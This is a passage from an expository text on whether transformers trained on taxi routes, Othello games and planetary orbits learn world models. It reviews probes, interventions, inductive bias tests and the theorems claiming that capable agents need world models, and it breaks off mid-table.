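Let L(q) be the set of continuations that the real map allows from state q, and M(s) the set that the network allows after route s. Networks give every move a nonzero probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed only if the network gives each move in it a probability above 1%.

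Suppose two routes, s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub>, lead to states q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>2</sub>. The boundary B contains the continuations that are possible from q<sub>1</sub> but fail from q<sub>2</sub> only at their last move. For the two intersections near the eastern edge, "east, east, east" is in the boundary, but "east, east, east, north" is not, because it fails before its last move. The network's boundary, B*, is defined the same way, but using M(s<sub>1</sub>) and M(s<sub>2</sub>).

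For routes to different places, there are two measures of distinction:

recall = |B ∩ (M(s<sub>1</sub>) \ M(s<sub>2</sub>))| / |B|

precision = |B* ∩ (L(q<sub>1</sub>) \ L(q<sub>2</sub>))| / |B*|

Here "\" means "but not in". Recall is the share of the real differences that appear in the network's output, and precision is the share of the differences in the network's output that are real.

The compression measure uses two routes to the same place. The same continuations are valid after both, so the real boundary is empty and any difference in what the network allows is a mistake. The researchers generated 30 continuations after the first route and counted the pair as a success only if the network also allowed all 30 after the second. This standard is strict, because about half of the pairs would fail even if each continuation had only a 2.3% chance of failing, independently of the others.

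### The taxi networks

The map of Manhattan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Vafa and colleagues generated training routes on it in three ways: shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides, shortest routes with random delays to imitate traffic, and random walks. Each training sequence gave the start and the destination, then the turns as compass directions, such as "N" or "SW". The state consists of the taxi's current intersection and the destination, because a ride should end only at its destination.

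The networks did very well on ordinary tests. Almost 100% of their top predictions were legal turns. For pairs of places that weren't in the training data, 96–99% of their routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe could read the taxi's position from the activations with 91–99% accuracy.

The new measures gave different results. For the last three columns of the table, the researchers replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a route to the destination.

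| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid rides, 1% of turns replaced | Valid rides, 10% replaced | Valid rides, 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with delays | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The detour result is the most damaging one for the network trained on shortest routes. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, so if each turn has a 1% chance of being replaced, roughly a third of rides include a detour. Valid rides fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests nearly every ride with a detour failed. Even the visitor with the list of routes could have looked up another route from the new intersection.

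The low distinction scores are harder to interpret. A network trained on shortest routes should give a very low probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, because taxis in its training data never take it. The measure then counts the turn as forbidden, even if the network represents the street. Detours are a fairer test because the researchers make the unusual turn themselves, and the network only has to continue legally.

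The random-walk network's compression score depends on how the researchers measured it. When they lowered the threshold from 1% to 0.01%, it rose to 0.79, and both distinction scores stayed at 0.97 or higher. When they compared only the next turn, the network's compression score was 100%, so the disagreements appear further along the route. The other two networks scored badly on all three measures at both thresholds.

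To illustrate these errors, Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by 6,400 of each network's routes, adding a false street only when a route could not be drawn with real ones. The map from the random-walk network still contained streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. For comparison, the researchers drew a map from correct routes in which they had changed turns at random, at the network's own error rate. This map was much closer to the real one.

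This comparison makes it unlikely that the strange streets came from scattered random errors. But it doesn't cover a driver who has a good map but is wrong about where the taxi is. Such a driver makes turns that would be right somewhere else, which could also produce strange streets.

The measures gave a more favourable result for Othello-GPT, the network in which interventions on the board had worked. The version trained on random games scored at least 0.98 on all three, and detours hardly affected it. But the version trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and its share of valid games fell to 66% when random legal moves replaced just 1% of its moves.

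Language models did badly on puzzles about three people in three seats. In these puzzles, "Ana is in seat 1 and Ben is in seat 2" leaves the same arrangement as "Ana is in seat 1 and Carl is in seat 3", so any further statement is consistent with both or with neither. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression score was only 0.21, even though it could write out its reasoning. The measure is strict, since one disagreement in five statements counts as a failure. GPT-4 would get roughly this score if its judgements were wrong independently about one time in six. That error rate is poor for such a simple puzzle, but it doesn't show that the model had no representation of the seats.

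### The map inside the random-walk network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the average for all intersections to get one direction per intersection. They could then identify the taxi's position by checking which direction best matched the current activations. This worked at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections.

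The original probe had already read the taxi's position 99% of the time, so the new evidence came from interventions. Beckmann and colleagues chose pairs of intersections one block from the same destination but requiring different turns to reach it. With the taxi at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the activations and added the other's. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then output the turn that would have been right from the other intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when the edit used random intersections.

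They also tested whether the network represents which streets connect which places. They inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. Out of 4,516 candidates, the correct neighbour ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. A separate set of probes identified the correct neighbour 89.2% of the time. As with Othello-GPT, the evidence is stronger for the state than for the transitions, but the first test gave the network much less of the ride's history than it normally has.

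The network appears to use that history to update the taxi's position step by step, working from where the taxi recently was rather than replaying the whole list of turns each time. On rides of about 30 moves, erasing the earlier positions from the network's activations reduced the accuracy of the current position from 99.8% to 14.8%. Erasing the earlier moves barely changed the accuracy.

Another signal in the activations, which the researchers call a "goal compass", encodes the direction of the destination. When they set it to a chosen direction, the taxi travelled that way with a median error of 18°. When they removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of rides that reached a distant destination fell from 94% to 23%. A network with a good street map can therefore still fail to reach most distant destinations.

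Because the network learned from random walks, its routes are usually almost four times as long as necessary. When Beckmann and colleagues changed one direction in its activations, the routes that reached their destination were only 1.26 times the shortest distance. Someone who saw only the usual routes would probably have concluded that the network couldn't plan efficient ones.

### Lost with a good map

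The failures came mainly from how the network stores positions. It packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its activations, where 244 dimensions hold 90% of the variation among intersections. Each intersection has its own direction, and these directions can't all be at right angles, so when one is active, others are partly active too. Researchers call this overlap superposition. It does little harm as long as the direction for the true position is clearly the strongest.

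The rides used to reconstruct the strange map were much harder than those in training, because the destination was typically 32 moves away instead of 9. The network was therefore often far into a ride and still far from its destination, which had almost never happened in training. The signal for the true position then became weaker and the noise stronger, so another intersection could become the most active, and the network might choose a turn that was legal there but not at its true position. Situations with at least 60 moves made and 20 to go accounted for 5.4% of the test but 57.4% of the rides that ended in an illegal turn.

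Many such confusions have no visible effect. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so a network that confuses two of them can still make a legal turn. In about two-thirds of cases the correct position becomes the strongest again within five moves.

Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by adding the direction for the taxi's true position after every move. The table shows how the network's results changed. For the detour test, they used the harshest version, in which the network's least likely legal turn replaces its own choice 75% of the time.

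| Test of the random-walk network | Before | With the position signal reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour rides that reached the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The researchers had to supply the correct position themselves, so this experiment is not a practical way to repair the model. But the extra signal could help only because the rest of the network could use it. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, which the experiment doesn't explain.

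The compression measure depended heavily on the rest of the ride. In 146 pairs of routes, the activations encoded the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. When the researchers kept the routes the same and moved the destination from a few blocks away to more than 60, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The network had represented both endpoints as the same intersection but made errors later in the ride.

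A high compression score can be misleading too. Early in its training, a similar network scored 0.40 even though only 1.8% of its rides stayed on real streets. This can happen because a network can allow the same continuations after two routes even when those continuations are wrong.

A valid ride requires a map, a correct position on it, a sense of direction and a way to turn these into a move. If the ride fails, the fault could be in any of these. We can reasonably infer that the map is missing only if we have evidence that the other parts work, and Vafa and colleagues did not have that evidence for the random-walk network.

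### The networks that had no such map

They were largely right about the other two networks. With the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes, and 17.1% in the one trained on routes with delays. Probes for the next intersection were right 23.5% and 12.2% of the time, respectively. But both networks had a working goal compass.

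The 12.7% figure understates how much information the shortest-route network contained about the taxi's position. A trained probe could read the position with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for the method based on averages. But when the researchers used the probe's directions to edit the position, they redirected the network in only 20.5% of cases, and even the better directions worked in only 35.5%. So the position information had limited influence on the network's turns.

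The training data probably explains the difference. A network can predict shortest routes fairly well from the direction of the destination and the turns that taxis usually take. Random walks reach each intersection by many routes and leave it by every street, so a network that predicts them has to track the taxi's position.

Ranking the networks by their behaviour gave the correct order. The two without a good map failed after a single detour, while the one with a good map failed mainly in long, unusual rides. The pattern of failures was more informative than the fact that all three failed.

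### Training a network to predict its own next state

A transformer, the type of network in these experiments and in most chatbots, can look back at every earlier token whenever it makes a prediction. Ordinary training therefore gives it little reason to keep a compact summary of the present state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, added such a reason. Alongside the transformer, they trained a small second network, f, to predict the transformer's next activations:

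h<sub>t+1</sub> ≈ f(h<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>t+1</sub>),

where h<sub>t</sub> stands for the transformer's final activations after t tokens and x<sub>t+1</sub> is the next token. This has the same form as a transition, with the activations as the state and the token as the action. The transformer learns to produce activations that make this prediction easier.

Teoh and colleagues proved that if both networks predict perfectly, h<sub>t</sub> contains everything in the past that is useful for predicting the future. This is because h<sub>t</sub> gives the probabilities for the next token, f then gives h<sub>t+1</sub>, and the two steps can repeat until the end of the sequence. After training, the transformer works without f.

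On random walks through Manhattan, this method raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71. It also raised the share of valid rides from 85% to 95% when there were random detours at 75% of turns. Training a network to predict several future tokens at once produced the same improvement on detours, but not on compression. Even the network with ordinary training did better than the original random-walk network, partly because it trained for six passes through the data instead of one. Its test was also easier, with destinations no more than 50 moves away instead of 100.

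Beckmann and colleagues ran the original, harder tests on the same networks, and the advantage of next-latent prediction almost disappeared. It scored 0.56 on compression, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training, and 78.5% on detours, compared with 77.5%. The differences inside the networks were larger, so the method seems to have improved their internal map more than their behaviour. Probes for the next intersection were right 94.8% of the time with next-latent prediction, compared with 81.9% for ordinary training, and a wrong intersection was the most active in 0.24% of steps, compared with 0.56%.

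The small second network, f, can also be useful by itself. In another experiment, Teoh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to track the order of five objects through 12 rearrangements. The transformer failed on sequences of 36, but when f started from the transformer's first state and did all the later updates itself, it was more than 95% accurate. It had learned a rule for a single step, which it could apply repeatedly.

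### An opponent that looks for mistakes

Random detours may miss the situations in which a network is weakest. In their study of chess networks, Balogh and Jelasity used one opponent that made the probe's board inaccurate and another that tried more directly to induce illegal moves. The second opponent plays whichever legal move leads the network to give the highest probability to an illegal reply.

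One of their networks had learned from 10 million random games by next-token prediction, and 99.86% of its moves in ordinary test games were legal. Against this opponent it broke the rules in 97.2% of 1,000 games. In about half of these failures it wrongly predicted that the game was over, and in most of the others it made an illegal move.

A network trained on 16 million human games seemed much more reliable when games began with ten moves from its training data, failing in only about 39% of them. When Balogh and Jelasity began with random legal moves instead, the opponent made it fail in 66.7% of games after 20 such moves and 86.4% after 60. The network had looked reliable partly because the earlier games stayed close to the sensible positions that people reach.

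Many of the networks also broke down suddenly after 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks don't rely on an abstract representation of the board, since whether a move is legal doesn't depend on how long the game has lasted. A simpler explanation is that these networks have a separate learned code for each place in a sequence, and training never adjusted the codes for later places. Networks that encode place differently could still make some legal moves after that point, which supports this explanation.

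An opponent of this kind can prove that a network doesn't always follow the rules, but a network with an imperfect model would fail the test, and so would one with no model. The type of mistake gives some information about the cause. A network that tries to move a piece from an empty square, or moves one of its opponent's pieces, is probably tracking the board incorrectly. The strongest opponent more often provoked other mistakes, such as moving a piece in a direction it can't go. These could come from an error in tracking the board, a wrong rule, or a failure to apply the right rule to the right board, and the moves alone don't show which.

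## Why a model should help in unfamiliar cases, and a test on planetary orbits

An illegal chess move in a strange position is a failure at the task the network trained on. A world model should be even more useful when the task itself is new, because one map can serve for finding routes, estimating distances or planning a bus line. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. The training examples fit many rules, which agree about the examples but disagree about other cases.
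2. A model of the state leaves only the rules that depend on the state.
3. The new case has the states and transitions that the model describes.
4. The system applies the model to the new task.

Suppose an examiner secretly marks each of the nine intersections in the town as safe or unsafe. The examiner describes nine routes from A1, one ending at each intersection, and says which end somewhere safe. The examiner then asks about eleven other routes. All 2,048 possible sets of answers fit the examples. A system that assumes the answer depends only on where a route ends, and that can work out where that is, is left with one.

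*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) bases its version of the argument on the "no free lunch" theorem. No learning method does better than any other on unseen cases when results are averaged over every rule that could have produced the data. A method that does well in practice must therefore lean towards the kinds of rule that hold in practice, and this leaning is called its inductive bias. A network that has learned a world model should lean towards rules that depend on the state.

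### How each premise can fail

Sometimes the examples leave nothing open. The visitor with the list of routes needs no map on an ordinary day.

A model of the state can also rule out too little. If the examiner's nine routes had ended at only five of the intersections, there would still be 16 ways to mark the other four, and the map would not help choose between them. In Othello, where almost every board is new, a system also needs some assumption about how the answers for similar boards are related.

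A model can also rule out too much. "East, south" and "east, east, south, west" both lead from A1 to B2, but the longer route would cost more by taxi. A system that assumed the fare depended only on the taxi's final position would miss this difference, while a system with no map would get it right if it counted the moves.

The new case may follow different rules from the old ones. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* points out that Newton's laws stop working close to the speed of light. A network that had learned them perfectly from planets would therefore mispredict the motion of particles in an accelerator.

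The last premise is the easiest to overlook. The taxi network trained on random walks had a good street map but lost track of its position on long rides. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, describes a network with a good map that it often failed to extend. Park trained it on seven geometric tasks involving 5,075 real cities, such as giving the distance between two cities or saying whether two line segments cross. The network received only code numbers for the cities, never their coordinates, but its activations formed a recognisable map of the world.

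Park then fine-tuned the network on 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. The network could use the new cities to a considerable extent in all seven tasks when it learned about them from questions about angles, but only for distances when it learned about them from questions about distances. A network that had the Atlantic cities in its training data from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so their location was not the problem. Park suspects that training on distances stores the new cities in a part of the activations that the other tasks don't use. This resembles the edited facts that made a language model output "Japan" without connecting to the model's other information about Japan.

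Success doesn't show that a system applied its model, either. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) found agents that did well even though their separate world models predicted badly.

### Testing what a network learns next

Vafa and colleagues turned the argument into a test, which they call an inductive bias probe. They invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on the state, fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on a few examples of each, and check how each copy answers new inputs. Unlike the probes described so far, this one doesn't read the network's activations. A network that relies on the state should give the same answer to inputs that lead to the same state, and should be able to give different answers to inputs that lead to different states.

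Let m<sub>D</sub>(x) be the network's answer to input x after it has trained on an artificial dataset D, and let φ(x) be the state that x leads to. When the answers are 0 or 1, the two scores are

R-IB = P( m<sub>D</sub>(x) = m<sub>D</sub>(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m<sub>D</sub>(x) = m<sub>D</sub>(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ).

R-IB is the probability that two inputs with the same state get the same answer. D-IB is the probability that two inputs with different states get different answers.

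A small example has three routes from A1 and four artificial tasks, one for each way of marking B2 and A3 with 0 or 1. The table shows how a network might answer.

| Correct marks for B2 and A3 | "East, south" (to B2) | "South, east" (to B2) | "East, east" (to A3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network makes one mistake, on "south, east" in the second row. The two routes to B2 get the same answer in three of the four tasks, so R-IB is 0.75. Comparing each of them with the route to A3 gives eight pairs of answers. Five pairs match, so D-IB is 1 − 5/8, or 0.375. A network that made no mistakes would score 1 on R-IB, but its D-IB would be 0.5 because random marks for two intersections match half the time. A network that answered 0 to everything would also score 1 on R-IB, but its D-IB would be 0. Vafa and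 colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative answer.

The scores depend only on whether two states are the same, so they aren't affected by whether a network encodes an Othello disc as "black" or as "mine". People also often adapt large networks to new tasks, and the test is closer to that use than an ordinary probe is.

### Lines and Othello boards

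The simplest world Vafa and colleagues tried was a line of two to five positions, where a traveller can step left, step right or stay put. The networks learned it well enough that their top predictions were always legal. The inductive bias scores were high for short lines but fell as the researchers added positions. On a line of five, a transformer scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. The best network, an older type called an LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92. An LSTM carries a running summary from each step to the next, which gives it an obvious place to store the traveller's position.

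For Othello, the transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time, and its scores were 0.70 and 0.62. Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves. They fine-tuned one network to output the whole board. Even when it got some discs wrong, its board often had exactly the same legal moves as the true one. They wrote that it had recovered "enough of" the board to work out the legal next moves. The inductive bias scores also support their explanation. The transformer's D-IB was only 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves, compared with 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves, and the other four types of network had a similar gap.

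However, these networks must track more than legal moves. Two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones two turns later, so a network that predicts whole games has to distinguish them. Changing a single disc in Othello-GPT's activations also changed its predictions to match the new board. It seems more likely that these networks do represent the board, but that training them to predict moves makes legal moves the most prominent feature, so they would tend to use legal moves first when learning a new task from a few examples.

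Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on three sensible questions about the board. The table compares a transformer already trained on Othello games with one trained from scratch on each question.

| New question | Trained on Othello first | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 95.6% | 75.4% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top half or the bottom half? | 96.5% | 85.5% |
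| Does Black have more discs on the edge? | 99.6% | 96.7% |

Training on Othello helped all five types of network with all three questions. None of the questions is about legal moves, so the networks had learned something about the board that they could use for other purposes.

Networks with better inductive bias scores tended to do worse on these questions, according to the paper's own tables, although Vafa and colleagues report the opposite. They combined the two scores into a ratio, R-IB / (1 − D-IB), which is higher for a better bias, and give correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, but these are absolute values. Calculated from the tables, the correlation between the ratio and accuracy across the ten networks is about −0.48 for the first question, −0.65 for the second and −0.96 for the third.

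One untrained network of an old type has a large influence on these figures. Its ratio is about 23, while no other network's is above 5, and it was among the least accurate. R-IB on its own is positively correlated with accuracy (0.53 to 0.77). But the untrained transformer scored as well as the trained one on R-IB and better on D-IB, and still answered far fewer questions correctly. The Othello scores are therefore weak evidence about how well a network can reuse what it has learned, and the transfer results are better.

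### From positions to forces

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, with the Sun at one focus. This was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

F = G m<sub>1</sub> m<sub>2</sub> / r²,

where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the planet and the Sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also covers falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses do not. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained to predict positions would pick up the law as well.

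They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and turned the positions at regular intervals into 20 billion tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen had an R² above 0.9999, and it stayed accurate when generating long stretches of an orbit.

The inductive bias probe then used 100 artificial tasks, each with 100 examples. The correct answers were weighted sums of the quantities in Newton's description of the state, such as a planet's position and velocity. The fine-tuned networks often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

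Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself. They first gave it 1% of the true forces on the planets of our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. To see what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five random samples of the predictions gave five different formulas, all wrong. Three of them did not contain the distance, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m<sub>1</sub>)).

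The examples contained enough information to find Newton's law. A very simple method, which received the true state and predicted the force by looking up the two most similar examples, led the same search to the law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the researchers drew all five samples at random, in the same way, from the predictions of one fine-tuned network. If the network had followed any simple law, right or wrong, the search should have found roughly the same formula each time. Five unrelated formulas suggest that no short formula fits the predictions well and that the search was fitting noise. The network still clearly failed to learn Newton's law, but this isn't evidence that it contains five separate laws.

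The Algorithmic Bridge objects that the model, with 109 million parameters, is about ten thousand times smaller than the largest language models. Vafa and colleagues also tested three leading language models from mid-2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor. Newton's law must have appeared many times in the training data of all three models, so they probably failed to recognize that it applied. Those models are now several generations old, and the experiment covered only five solar systems.

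### Did the test damage the network?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, blame the test, because fine-tuning changes all of a network's weights and may destroy the knowledge the test is meant to find. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the network's weights fixed and trained only a linear probe to read the force from its activations. The table shows how closely each method's predictions followed the true force on 50 sets of solar systems outside the range of the training data.

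| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the network's activations | 0.91 | 25% |
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Fine-tuning only the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

So the network had computed something close to the force, but fine-tuning made it predict forces less accurately than a probe that didn't use the network. A formula fitted to the probe's output contained Newton's 1/r² and a leftover term.

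Internò and colleagues think fine-tuning erased the network's record of speed and distance, because every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass and a network could fit such narrow data without them. But in the neurons that changed most, the best correlation with speed and distance fell by only about 0.15, so "erased" is too strong. Narrow data also can't explain why the network failed on the 10,000 simulated systems, whose stars varied in mass.

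Their main result still changes what the orbit experiment shows. Vafa and colleagues found that the network doesn't use Newton's quantities when it learns something new, but Internò and colleagues found that it contains approximate versions of them. Both can be true. Park's network also contained a map that did not guide what it learned about the Atlantic cities. Someone who wants forces from the orbit network should train a small readout without changing the rest of the network.

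### How to get Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a problem with how the network took in positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Each token was initially represented by random numbers, so the network had to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. It only partly learned this. The best linear readout of a coordinate from the tokens' numbers had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Position errors matter a lot for gravity, because a 10% error in distance produces a roughly 20% error in force. Later layers may have corrected some of the error, which would explain how Internò and colleagues could read the force at all.

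On a simpler problem, predicting sine waves, Liu and colleagues measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D<sup>−1.15</sup> V<sup>1.33</sup>.

Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions are similar from the start. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues attributed this to small errors that build up when a network predicts from its own earlier predictions, which made simulated planets crash into their star or fly away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training taught the network to recover from such errors, and it then predicted orbits better than a network with bins, whatever the amount of data.

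With the last 100 positions available, this network represented the shape of the orbit but still had no precise representation of the force. Linear probes could read the ellipse's length, width and orientation with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues limited the network to the last two positions, the probes read the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9.

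Basic mechanics explains why two positions have this effect. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r<sub>t+1</sub> ≈ 2r<sub>t</sub> − r<sub>t−1</sub> + aΔt²,

where a is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the star. Two points are too few to fit an ellipse directly, so the simplest way to predict the third is to compute the acceleration. With 100 points, a network can fit the curve and continue it.

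Liu and colleagues made their problem easier than the original by giving the star the same mass in every orbit, while the stars in the earlier simulations varied tenfold in mass. Two positions show how fast a planet is moving and in which direction, but a third is needed to show how strongly the star pulls on it. A network given only two positions could not have handled stars of unknown mass.

They also didn't fine-tune their networks on new tasks, so nobody knows whether the Newtonian one would pass the test that the original failed. They used only linear probes, without interventions. The evidence is better for a simpler system. IAIFI, a physics and AI research institute, describes a transformer that was trained on oscillators and internally computes the matrix exponential, a standard tool for predicting how oscillators move. The researchers used causal tests as well as correlations.

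### Is an ellipse a world model?

By the definition used so far, the network that fits ellipses arguably has a world model, although Liu and colleagues call it "Keplerian" and regard it as a curve-fitter that lacks real physical insight. A planet's position and velocity determine its future path around a given star. So do the size, shape and orientation of its ellipse, together with its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel. Both descriptions specify the same state, and someone who knows the star's mass can convert either into the other. Each makes different facts easy to read, much as binary and base three do for the number fourteen.

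This also makes the original result harder to interpret, because the artificial tasks in the orbit experiment were weighted sums of Newton's quantities. A network with a perfect model based on ellipses would have had to learn a complicated conversion from 100 examples, and might have scored badly even though it represented the full state. The Othello test avoids this problem because it checks only whether two states are the same.

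So which model is better for a network to have depends on the task. The Keplerian network predicted undisturbed orbits far ahead with smaller errors than the Newtonian network, because fitting a curve through 100 points averages out the noise in the individual points.

The Newtonian network should do better if something disturbs the planet, such as a push from a passing object. Two positions after the push are enough to compute the next one from the force, but the Keplerian network would still be fitting a curve to data that includes dozens of positions from the old orbit. If the planet was moving in a circle and the push made it 42% faster, it would leave the star for good, and no ellipse would fit its path. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian network to generalise better to cases this unfamiliar, but they didn't test it.

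## Whether competent behaviour requires a world model

A world model can help with unfamiliar tasks without being necessary for them, but some researchers claim that any sufficiently capable agent must have one. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes language models trained to simulate AI agents' environments, cites a 2025 theorem as proof that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents. Several such theorems exist, and they differ considerably in their assumptions and in how they define a model.

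### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early result is in Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady, as a heating system does with the temperature of a house. Let S be the state of the system, R the regulator's response and Z the outcome, which depends on both: Z = ψ(R, S). Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome,

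H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator follows a function from states to responses, R = h(S).

Suppose that on mild days the heating sometimes stays off, which leaves the house at 20°C, and sometimes runs, which warms it to 25°C. The outcomes would be less spread out if the regulator more often chose the response that leads to the more common temperature, so this regulator isn't optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to a given state only if the outcome stays the same. Always using just one of those responses doesn't change the entropy of the outcomes, and doing this for every state gives the function h.

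Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model because a function h translates the system's states into the regulator's responses. In the house, h might translate "cold" into "heat" and "hot" into "cool". But h can be any function, even one that gives the same response to every state. A cellar that stays at 12°C all year needs no heating or cooling, so its simplest optimal regulator does nothing, yet this definition still counts that regulator as a model of the weather. h also doesn't represent how the weather changes. The regulator in the proof can respond directly to the present state, so it doesn't need memory or prediction.

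The paper's title also overstates its result. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that a regulator can be optimal without being a model, for example by choosing at random between two responses that work equally well. They call such regulators unnecessarily complex. Low entropy doesn't mean success either, since the temperature of a house that is always at 5°C has zero entropy. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, concludes that the theorem is not evidence that agents need internal models, because its definition of a model covers systems that don't use one.

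One repair of the theorem, in John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), gives the regulator a harder task. The regulator observes the system, stores a limited summary, and learns its goal only later. If the possible goals are varied enough, the smallest summary that allows the best response to all of them must record how probable each state of the system is. Such a summary is much closer to a world model. Similarly, a visitor who could study the town's streets only before learning where to go would have to remember the streets rather than a single route.

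Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, kept the broad claim but changed the definition of a model. They showed that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates as its sensors receive new input. For each internal state of the regulator, the observer takes the belief to be the set of environment states that might accompany it while regulation is succeeding. The belief may be trivial, such as "the environment is in some state where doing nothing works". It also depends partly on the observer, who chooses what counts as success. Because the theorem applies to every good regulator, it can't distinguish those that have a model from those that don't.

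### Adapting when the environment changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider a more demanding kind of competence, in which an agent makes good decisions after a wide range of changes to its environment, including random mixtures of changes. They proved that one can work out from the agent's decisions which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, among all those that affect its success.

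For example, an agent might bet on whether a lamp is lit without seeing it. The experimenter turns the switch on and then, with a probability q that the agent knows, unplugs the lamp. If the lamp would otherwise light with probability p, the chance that it is lit is (1 − q)p, and the agent should stop betting on "lit" when this falls below one half. If it changes its bet at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.8. The experimenter can find the probability with the switch off in a similar way. If the two probabilities differ, the switch affects the lamp.

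If an agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the causal model recovered from them is slightly inaccurate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall when the shortfall is small. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after any such change.

The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as forecasts and classifications. It also applies to the agent's decisions after each change, regardless of how the agent arrived at them. An agent that could practise with the unplugged lamp might get the information that way. The result is therefore most informative about agents that respond correctly to a change at once.

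### Reading a map from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves the theorem that *Qwen-AgentWorld* relies on. The theorem covers agents that act on an environment with a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can see the state, can get from any state to any other, and doesn't choose at random. Its chance of achieving a goal it is given is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. A goal can have several steps and offer alternatives, and its depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

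Suppose that the street from B2 to B3 in the town with nine intersections now has an unreliable drawbridge. A traveller who tries to cross succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays at B2. A questioner who doesn't know this probability gives a traveller at B2 a goal with two alternatives:

- go north first, then try the bridge ten times and cross at most k times; or
- go south first, then try the bridge ten times and cross more than k times.

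The traveller returns to B2 before each attempt. The questioner asks about one value of k after another and only needs to see the first move.

| k | Chance of at most k crossings | Chance of more than k crossings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
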